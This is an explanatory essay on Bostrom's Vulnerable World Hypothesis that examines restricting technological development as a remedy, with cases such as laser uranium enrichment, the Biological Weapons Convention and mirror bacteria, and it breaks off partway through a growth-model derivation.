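# Restricting technological development as a remedy in Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

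## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four remedies

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and precisely stated the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and considered four ways to protect civilization if the hypothesis is true. The most obvious is to restrict technological development, but he concluded that this holds only limited promise.

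Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial), and the rest are gray (moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. The inventions that let Europeans project power across the oceans were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent things. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include institutional designs, ideologies and scientific ideas as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a device.

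Bostrom illustrates the idea with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the excluded researchers would speculate about the reason for the ban, and some would work it out. Employees would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating the materials would work little better, because glass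 and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people flee the cities while governments watch everyone and execute those who hold forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes". In *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), an on-stage TED conversation, the interviewer Chris Anderson suggested that if large nuclear reactions were that easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve, which would be a reason to think the scenario too far-fetched to teach anything. Bostrom answered that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as a stack of ten blocks, which anyone can build but nobody finds in nature. The physics of the 1930s happened to turn out well, and the physicists could not have known that it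 would before they did it.

### The exact claim

The formal version of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

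1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
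3. *Diverse motives.* There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human range of motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy is thus partial, and it exists within states as well as between them. Well-run states try hard to prevent murder, but some murders still happen. The world can tolerate this as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

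Civilizational devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold far short of human extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thought a lesser catastrophe would be enough. He supposes that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions. A lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so a probability estimated for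 one threshold does not apply to another.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. When Anderson asked him whether our world is vulnerable, Bostrom said it was hard to say. He said the urn may well contain black balls, but it may also contain golden ones that would protect against them, and he did not know which would come out first.

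### Four types of vulnerability

A black ball can do its damage in different ways, and the differences decide which remedy would work.

A **Type-1** vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use it despite any threat of punishment, makes devastation extremely likely. The standard example is easy nukes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people, and a few hundred of them acting independently could each destroy a city. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce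 a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years.

In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, which made striking first much less attractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and come through fairly well itself. Each side would then have had reason to strike for fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

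**Type-2b** covers cases in which a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In the example, "worse global warming", drivers and electricity users each contribute only slightly, but the same greenhouse gas emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful, and clean energy is harder to develop.

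In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation. A high-energy physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists who analysed this possibility found the chance negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at the most. They had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. A government that runs a known risk because its enemy might develop the technology first is in a Type-2a situation. In a Type-0 case, even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would wrongly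 believe that the technology would do more good than harm.

### How the remedies follow from the definition

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if two things hold together: technological development continues, and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Remove either and the prediction no longer follows, which is why Bostrom can say that a vulnerable world is not a doomed one. It is also where his list of remedies comes from:

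1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change the distribution of motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the ordinary human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Restriction aims to prevent a black-ball technology from being invented. The other three remedies (changing people's motives, policing and global governance) each alter one feature of the default condition and let invention continue. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's article, Ćirković observes that all three features become relevant only after the dangerous technology has been invented. Surveillance may catch someone who is about to use a weapon, but by then somebody has already found out how to make it. Ćirković also complains that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous.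 This matters particularly for restriction, because a society could keep developing technology but avoid certain branches, and so might never acquire the capabilities that would devastate it.

The word "sufficiently" in the definition is important too, because a change to one feature may leave a given vulnerability just as dangerous as before. Changing motives is the clearest example. Bostrom estimates that if a campaign of persuasion halved the apocalyptic residual, Type-1 risk would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people a future black ball would require, perhaps one or perhaps many thousands. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the residual helps only when the required number falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so over a range of three to six orders this covers between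 a tenth and a twentieth of the cases. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a, where the actors are few and it would help a great deal if two rival powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. It is unpromising again for Type-2b, since Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income would tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. Doubling the gain needed to tempt people would save civilization only if the gain on offer lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

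Preventive policing is the remedy aimed at Type-1 vulnerabilities. It is the capacity to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no punishment deters, before they carry out a destructive act. Bostrom illustrates it with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and alerts a human officer to suspicious activity, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, he calculates, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Such a system would do little against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where the state is itself the danger. Most Type-2b problems do not need it. Emissions, for example, build up slowly, and a government can penalize polluters afterwards.

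The remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is global governance, a dependable way of making states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect. A global authority could deal with the safe first strike by ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then sending inspectors. Bostrom and van der Merwe define the condition as a world order with a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a sufficiently dominant power, or a very robust system of cooperation between states. The same authority could make every country do its share against a Type-2b problem. Some dangers would require both policing and governance. If one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would expose all the others.

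Type-0 fits this scheme badly because Bostrom defines it so that even well-coordinated actors would proceed, and it involves no criminal for the police to intercept. He claims only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. He also grants that both could go very wrong, for example by shielding despots from rebellion, or by leaving no rival system to learn from if a bad ideology captured a world government. He does not say whether they would be worth having on balance. They would also be slow to build, and he can imagine cases in which a discovery is misused within days.

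### Joy's call for relinquishment

The idea of restricting dangerous technology is older than the hypothesis. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for it in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). His worry was close to what Bostrom would later call a Type-1 vulnerability. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies, unlike bombs, might also copy themselves.

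Joy considered other solutions before settling on restriction. Colonizing space would leave most people behind. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, seemed to him at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate afterwards, so a country would be safer if it never made them.

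Joy did not think the precedent would be easy to repeat. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the line between commercial and military uses was blurred. Enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the resulting loss of privacy. His version of restriction therefore included much of the monitoring that Bostrom lists as a separate remedy. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Joy, however, had proposed stopping only the technologies he judged too dangerous to pursue.

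## Three ways to restrict technology: a general halt, selective limits and a change of order

Bostrom considers three kinds of restriction, from the most sweeping to the mildest, and judges them differently. *General relinquishment* means stopping all technological development. *Selective restriction*, the kind Joy proposed, means halting or slowing particular dangerous lines of development while the rest continue. *Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after. It may involve selective restriction, but a funder who only speeds up vaccine research is also practising it.

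All three act on technology that nobody has finished developing. Limits on information, materials and access apply to technology that already exists, as when a government classifies a weapon design, controls the sale of plutonium or vets laboratory staff. Bostrom thinks controls on materials work well against some threats, though not against easy nukes, and he calls censorship a stopgap at best. Censorship can even backfire, as when a dispute among scientists over whether to publish certain avian flu results drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. The distinction between the two groups is not entirely sharp, since secrecy about one invention can hold back the next. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reports that American secrecy orders on patents reduced follow-on invention even after the government had lifted them.

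### A general halt

Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", partly because it would be almost impossible to carry out. He defines "technology" broadly enough to include new ways of organizing an army, so a complete stop would require people nearly everywhere in the world to stop inventing, not only those in laboratories.

His other reason is that a successful halt would keep civilization at roughly its present level for good. He calls this permanent stagnation and considers it an existential catastrophe, which he defines as either the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent ruin of its future potential. A halt could therefore qualify without killing anyone. Counting it as a catastrophe is a judgement about value, and a reader who cares mainly about people alive today may not share it. But a halt would harm those people too, because they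 would go on dying of ageing and humanity might never learn to deflect a meteor.

The stagnation argument applies only to a permanent halt. Stopping all invention for ten years would avoid that objection, although it would be about as hard to arrange. Neither the stagnation argument nor the difficulty of arranging a general halt counts against giving up a single line of research, and Bostrom says that forgoing particularly dangerous lines can make sense.

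### Selective restriction and laser enrichment

Bostrom's main example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Most power reactors need slightly enriched uranium and some bombs need highly enriched uranium, so an enrichment technology can serve either purpose. He reasons that any method requiring less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread, and that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for this. He would prefer enrichment to become harder and more expensive.

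The physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen had already calculated that if laser enrichment halved the cost of enrichment and companies passed on the whole saving, the average American household would save about 66 cents a month on energy. They then made generous assumptions about the growth of nuclear power and the price of uranium, but limited the technology to a quarter of the market, the most its developers expected within 15 years. This gave a saving of at most 45 cents a month. Slakey and Cohen asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess the risk of weapons proliferation before licensing a plant. According to a digest by Loehrke and Cochran (2012), in *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation*, R. Scott Kemp, whose 2012 article Bostrom cites, also wanted a study of whether the benefits outweighed that risk.

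The nuclear policy analyst James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, finds the balance less obvious. If the United States refused a licence, the Australian company that invented the process might take it to another country, or other states might develop laser enrichment on their own. Acton complains that the government never tried to find out. The NRC held that proliferation, apart from the handling of classified information, was the executive branch's responsibility. The executive branch ignored the issue, and in September 2012 the NRC licensed a plant in North Carolina. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the applicant, GE Hitachi, and reportedly consisted of four pages of analysis and three of author biographies.

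GE Hitachi never built the plant. CSIS's *SILEX*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, attributes this to low uranium prices. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that the licence ended in January 2021, when the developer, Global Laser Enrichment, changed hands, and that the new owners applied in June 2025 to build in Paducah, Kentucky. The NRC has now approved that plant too. Its review took 16 months, half as long as its earlier reviews of enrichment plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (1 December 2026). The US Department of Energy is helping to fund the project. The company has not yet made a final investment decision and aims to start commercial operation by 2030.

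The American government is promoting laser enrichment, a technology that Bostrom thought it fairly obvious people should leave alone. One reason is a benefit he did not weigh, a larger domestic supply of enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, explains in *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* that the United States imports more than 70 per cent of its enriched uranium and that the Paducah plant could more than double domestic production. The organization still warns that smaller plants would be easier to hide. CSIS concludes that governments should manage the technology rather than halt it, with tighter export controls, new inspection methods and more openness from developers.

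Laser enrichment was a favourable case for selective restriction. Critics had identified the danger before the first licence was granted, and a single regulator could have refused it. In his survey of past bans, Sandberg finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. Human reproductive cloning has stayed rare because there is little demand for it. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Laser enrichment was under one authority, but the government came to want the technology. Restriction is harder still where many states or companies must comply.

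The United States has shown restraint over a related technology, reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. President Ford announced a temporary moratorium on reprocessing in 1976, and President Carter extended the moratorium indefinitely. Under this strategy, which Acton calls "desist and discourage", a state gives up a technology and urges others to do the same. Most other states have also chosen not to reprocess, though this does not prove that the American example persuaded them.

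A common objection to such restraint is that someone else will develop the technology anyway. Slakey and Cohen answer that rogue states have historically acquired enrichment technologies only after others had proved them on an industrial scale, so holding back delays them. Bostrom replies more generally that if a scientist's work makes no difference to the date of a discovery, it wastes time and money and should stop for that reason. If the work does bring the discovery forward, he argues, stopping will delay it, and even a month could matter.

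### Why the order of inventions matters

Delaying a technology may be useful even if every possible technology will arrive in the end, because the order of arrival is still open. Sandberg takes seriously Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. But he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he suggests that the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if people had invented vaccines earlier.

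Ideally, a defence arrives before the danger it protects against. Where this is impossible, Bostrom wants the gap between the two to be as short as possible, so that civilization can survive it through other countermeasures or luck.

Suppose, for illustration, that once a dangerous technology exists, there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month until the defence is in place. The chance of disaster over a gap of *n* months is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 21 per cent for a gap of 24 months. If researchers hold back the dangerous technology for a year and the defence arrives on its original date, the gap shrinks to 12 months and the risk falls to about 11 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by a year would have the same effect. Shortening the 24-month gap by Bostrom's single month would cut the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point, which is a large reduction if the disaster would kill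 a billion people.

On these assumptions, the delay does not reduce the risk if the defence is delayed equally. A 24-month gap that starts a year later still carries a 21 per cent risk. This could easily happen if a government slowed a whole field, because the people who understand a dangerous pathogen are often the ones who could develop a vaccine against it. A delay is also wasted if it is not used to prepare safeguards. In laser enrichment, fourteen years passed between the two American licences, yet CSIS and NTI both say that international inspection methods, designed for the older centrifuge plants, still need updating.

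If the gap never closes, delay can only postpone the disaster. At 1 per cent a month, the cumulative risk reaches 70 per cent after ten years and 91 per cent after twenty, and it keeps approaching certainty. Bostrom accepts that changing the order of inventions does not solve vulnerabilities for which protection is much harder to develop than destruction. It would also fail where destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's control over nature is close to the maximum possible. He still sees some value in postponement, because civilization may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions and many people would prefer a disaster to come after their own lifetimes.

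The least realistic assumption in the example is that the monthly risk is constant. A new technology may be hard to use at first and become easier as knowledge spreads, which would make the later months of a gap the most dangerous. The simple calculation would then underestimate how much risk closing the gap early removes.

### Telling which lines are dangerous

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a dangerous line of research from a harmless one before it produces anything. The technology scholar David Collingridge observed in 1980 that people can still steer a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and it is hard to change.

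Bostrom admits that differential technological development "doesn't really make sense" in his original urn model, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore modifies the model. The balls now have different textures that are correlated with colour, which gives some idea of a ball's colour before anyone takes it out. Elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling on one drags others along. The urn is also long and narrow, because some technologies must come before others, and many people are reaching in at once. Bostrom thinks even imperfect hints about colour already justify staying away from bioweapons, thinking twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and supporting better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

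Experts have badly misread the hints. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells this story, still thinks foresight is possible in some cases. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones.

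Another difficulty, which the scientist Michael Nielsen raises in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), is that people may understand a technology well and still disagree about whether it is protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines could help an aggressor protect its own population from a disease it releases. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, and others call them obviously offensive. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could reduce other risks, but Nielsen suspects few people would now agree.

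Nielsen's geoengineering example is weaker than his others. Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, but Nielsen says he treats geoengineering as obviously offensive, although many people see it as protection against climate change. This suggests that narrower categories would settle some of the disagreements, though not the one about missile shields, where the effect depends on how a rival reacts. Nielsen does not abandon the idea. He wants people with different views to assess each line of work independently and reassess it regularly.

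Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on foresight too early. He proposes a systematic map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which would show what each invention depends on and where the dangerous branches lie. People could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to the despair of a driver whose car has broken down and who has no idea which of its tens of thousands of parts has failed. A good mechanic, however, knows roughly how the parts fit together and which ones tend to break. Researchers could begin the map with expert surveys, patent analysis and "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics would allow future engineers to build.

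Ćirković responds to the objection that such a map would be impossibly complex by pointing out that many confident claims of impossibility have failed. Auguste Comte, for instance, thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Ćirković concedes that this does not show the map to be feasible, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too generous to the proposal, because nobody has watched other civilizations develop their technologies the way a mechanic has watched many similar cars break down. A partial map, covering the next steps in a field such as biotechnology, is much more plausible than a complete one.

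Even a partial map could be dangerous because, as Bostrom notes, assessing a risk can increase it by producing harmful information. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives the example of the weapons designer Ted Taylor, who told a journalist that a very simple bomb design existed but didn't fully describe it. A physicist who read the interview worked out such a design. Those who drew the map would have to keep parts of it secret, and would then face the problems of secrecy that Bostrom describes.

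### Paying for protection

Even when people can identify a protective technology, somebody has to pay for it. Bostrom addresses his advice to researchers, funders and others who care "altruistically about long-term outcomes". Nielsen thinks this leaves out the main problem, which is that safety is often a public good. People benefit from a public good whether or not they have paid, so companies have too little reason to supply it.

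Markets supply safety when the customer bears an obvious and immediate risk. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet, and three of them crashed within a year. The aircraft never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets work badly when harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Most of the harm from a black ball would likewise fall on people who had no part in buying or selling it.

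Nielsen's suggested remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the harm that its product does to others. He raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", similar in some ways to a carbon tax, but sees complications, because the same product may also benefit the public and because much of the harm lies in the future. The delay is a severe problem for the disasters Bostrom has in mind, because no government could collect the tax after civilization had collapsed. It would have to charge for the risk beforehand, which would require an estimate of that risk and so raise the problem of foresight again. Nielsen also defends bans as a partial measure, comparing them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

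Sandberg puts more weight on speeding up protection than on slowing danger. Researchers resist cuts to their field but readily follow new money, and a protective project may need only one funder who sees its value. Governments and companies made solar power cheap in this way, with the price of a solar module falling by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. Sandberg is more cautious about the Manhattan and Apollo projects, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race. He expects the approach to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the danger and improves on something that already exists. A current example is the effort to develop new encryption before quantum computers can break the old kind.

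A defensive technology offers protection only once people adopt it. From the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks intended to prevent unauthorized use. The locks were mandatory, but resentment in the military delayed them for years. Sandberg notes that officers may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros.

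## Why Bostrom thinks restriction is not enough, and what critics reply

Bostrom does not set out his case against relying on restriction in one place. His passage on relinquishment dwells on permanent stagnation and on vulnerabilities that last too long for a delay to help. His reasons for expecting people to break a ban come elsewhere, in the easy nukes story, in his remarks on incentives and in the notes. Together they give an argument with four premises:

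1. Many people can make or publish a dangerous discovery independently, and one of them is enough to defeat a ban.
2. Profit, prestige and national security reward those who go ahead.
3. Some vulnerabilities would outlast any delay.
4. A restriction reliable enough to protect civilization would itself need policing and global governance.

If these premises are true, restriction cannot give general protection while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. Bostrom does not state the fourth premise, which is inferred from his text. The conclusion is consistent with his support for holding back particular technologies.

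### Why a ban would leak

The government in the easy nukes story would have to close every university physics department to enforce its ban on nuclear physics. Even people with no wish to destroy a city could leak the secret. Bostrom expects some of the excluded researchers who worked it out to tell colleagues in order to impress them, and an opponent of the ban might publish it to show that the ban was useless.

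In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* similarly published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment keep producing the weapons.

Bostrom connects such cases with the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for someone to carry out an unwise act when many actors can each do it alone and judge it differently, even if they all want the same outcome. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1 per cent, 100 actors give a 63 per cent chance that someone acts, and 500 give 99 per cent. To keep the chance below 10 per cent with 100 actors, *p* would have to fall to roughly 0.1 per cent.

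The formula holds only if the actors decide independently. Scientists in one field read the same papers and talk to each other, so their judgements tend to agree. If all 100 reasoned identically, the chance that someone acted would be 1 per cent, the same as for a single actor. Real communities fall between full independence and identical reasoning, and norms can change how independently their members decide. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who described the unilateralist's curse in 2016, proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should give weight to what others in their position think. This might restrain a well-meaning scientist, but not a member of the apocalyptic residual.

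The number of actors also varies widely between technologies. Thousands of people might be able to combine two published results in biology, but very few organizations can build a uranium enrichment plant. The first premise is therefore strong for cheap technologies that depend mainly on knowledge, and much weaker for those that need large facilities.

### Why people would go ahead anyway

Bostrom pictures a crowd of prospectors reaching into the urn "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations". Science rewards whoever publishes first, regardless of whether the discovery might be a black ball. Fear of a rival can be an even stronger motive. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat.

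To show how far fear of a rival might push people, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed another ten years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have tested the bomb because they could not count on Hitler to stop for a 1 per cent risk.

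The mathematician John von Neumann held a similar view of restraint in the 1950s. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he called the prohibition of technology "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He thought a society could do this only if the disasters it feared had already happened.

Even a ban that everyone obeyed for a time might not be enough. Bostrom suspects that there may never be a technology that protects cities against nuclear explosions. If so, an easy way to cause them would leave the world permanently vulnerable, and a ban on discovering it would have to last forever. The risk of failure would build up over the years, as it builds up with the number of actors in the unilateralist's curse. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century.

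A lasting ban would require somebody to find the laboratories that broke it and deal with the states that refused to join. This reasoning underlies the fourth premise, and Bostrom comes close to stating it. He writes in a note that appeals for caution may achieve little where risk-takers gain profit or prestige, and that the solution may then require stronger global governance. He also lists regulating development races among the tasks of such governance. On this reading, the remedies are not true rivals, because policing and governance are partly the means of restricting technology.

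The premise is easy to overstate, however, because how much policing a restriction needs depends on how many people could break it. Inspecting a few dozen large plants requires far less surveillance than making everyone wear a camera.

### The record of restraint

Restrictions have sometimes worked. Bostrom concedes that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, dealt successfully with a global problem. But governments acted after scientists had found the damage, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at a tolerable cost. Bostrom imagines a world in which CFCs were useful to industry on a far greater scale and had dramatic delayed effects on the climate. The protocol also phased out products already on the market rather than preventing their invention.

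The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer but less encouraging precedent. It bans developing biological weapons as well as possessing them. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who might have caught the violation, and the ban did not hold when one superpower feared that the other was cheating. Bostrom still wants governments to strengthen the convention and maintain the taboo on these weapons. The taboo has some value, because a state that wants the weapons now has to hide them.

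Nuclear weapons offer better evidence that states can resist a strong incentive. Only nine states have them, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. Germany and Japan could build them but have not. Their alliances with the United States reduce their need for a bomb, and because plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to make, inspectors have something to look for. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would not require these materials, so inspectors would lose that advantage.

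Attempts to hold back knowledge have a poorer record. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission before the war, but others refused. American agencies failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Bostrom cautions that a completely successful attempt to suppress a discovery might never become public. The known cases may therefore make restraint look harder than it is.

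#### Mirror life

The most interesting current case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and known organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The United Nations University warns that mirror cells could resist natural barriers and predators as they spread through the environment or human populations, and that some scenarios could threaten humanity. It considers the risk low for mirror molecules that cannot replicate.

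Mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), published by RAND. So scientists are discussing restraint well before the invention, as Bostrom would want. At a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

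No such moratorium has followed. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium was in place. It is also not obvious where a moratorium should begin. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and that mirror genomes or proteomes (complete sets of proteins) could be key steps on the way. Some of the same chemistry could help researchers develop medicines. Ireland (2026) observes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving difficult even though experts largely agree on the danger.

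The incentives to build mirror bacteria are nevertheless unusually weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, and finds that by most accounts the bacteria lack substantial benefits. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, are more hopeful about possible uses, such as more stable medicines and long-term data storage, but no government believes it must build mirror bacteria before a rival does. If scientists refrain from making them, that will be good evidence that a research community can overcome the unilateralist's curse when it sees a danger early, though weaker evidence about technologies that promise wealth or military power.

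### Could slowing down increase the risk?

Economists have also objected that restriction, by slowing progress, may make a catastrophe more likely in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy that produces consumption goods, which create risk, and safety goods, which reduce it. As people grow richer, they value additional consumption less relative to staying alive, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Annual risk may first rise and then fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but brings the safer period closer.

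The outcome depends on what Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect, which is how risk changes when consumption and safety grow in the same proportion. If this effect raises risk moderately, shifting resources into safety can bring risk down again, but if it raises risk too steeply and research yields diminish too fast, no allocation of resources prevents an eventual catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a later paper with the same title, separated the argument from wealth from a simpler one about time. They call the chance of catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate, δ. Suppose it depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk is then the sum, over all the levels civilization passes through, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

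∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

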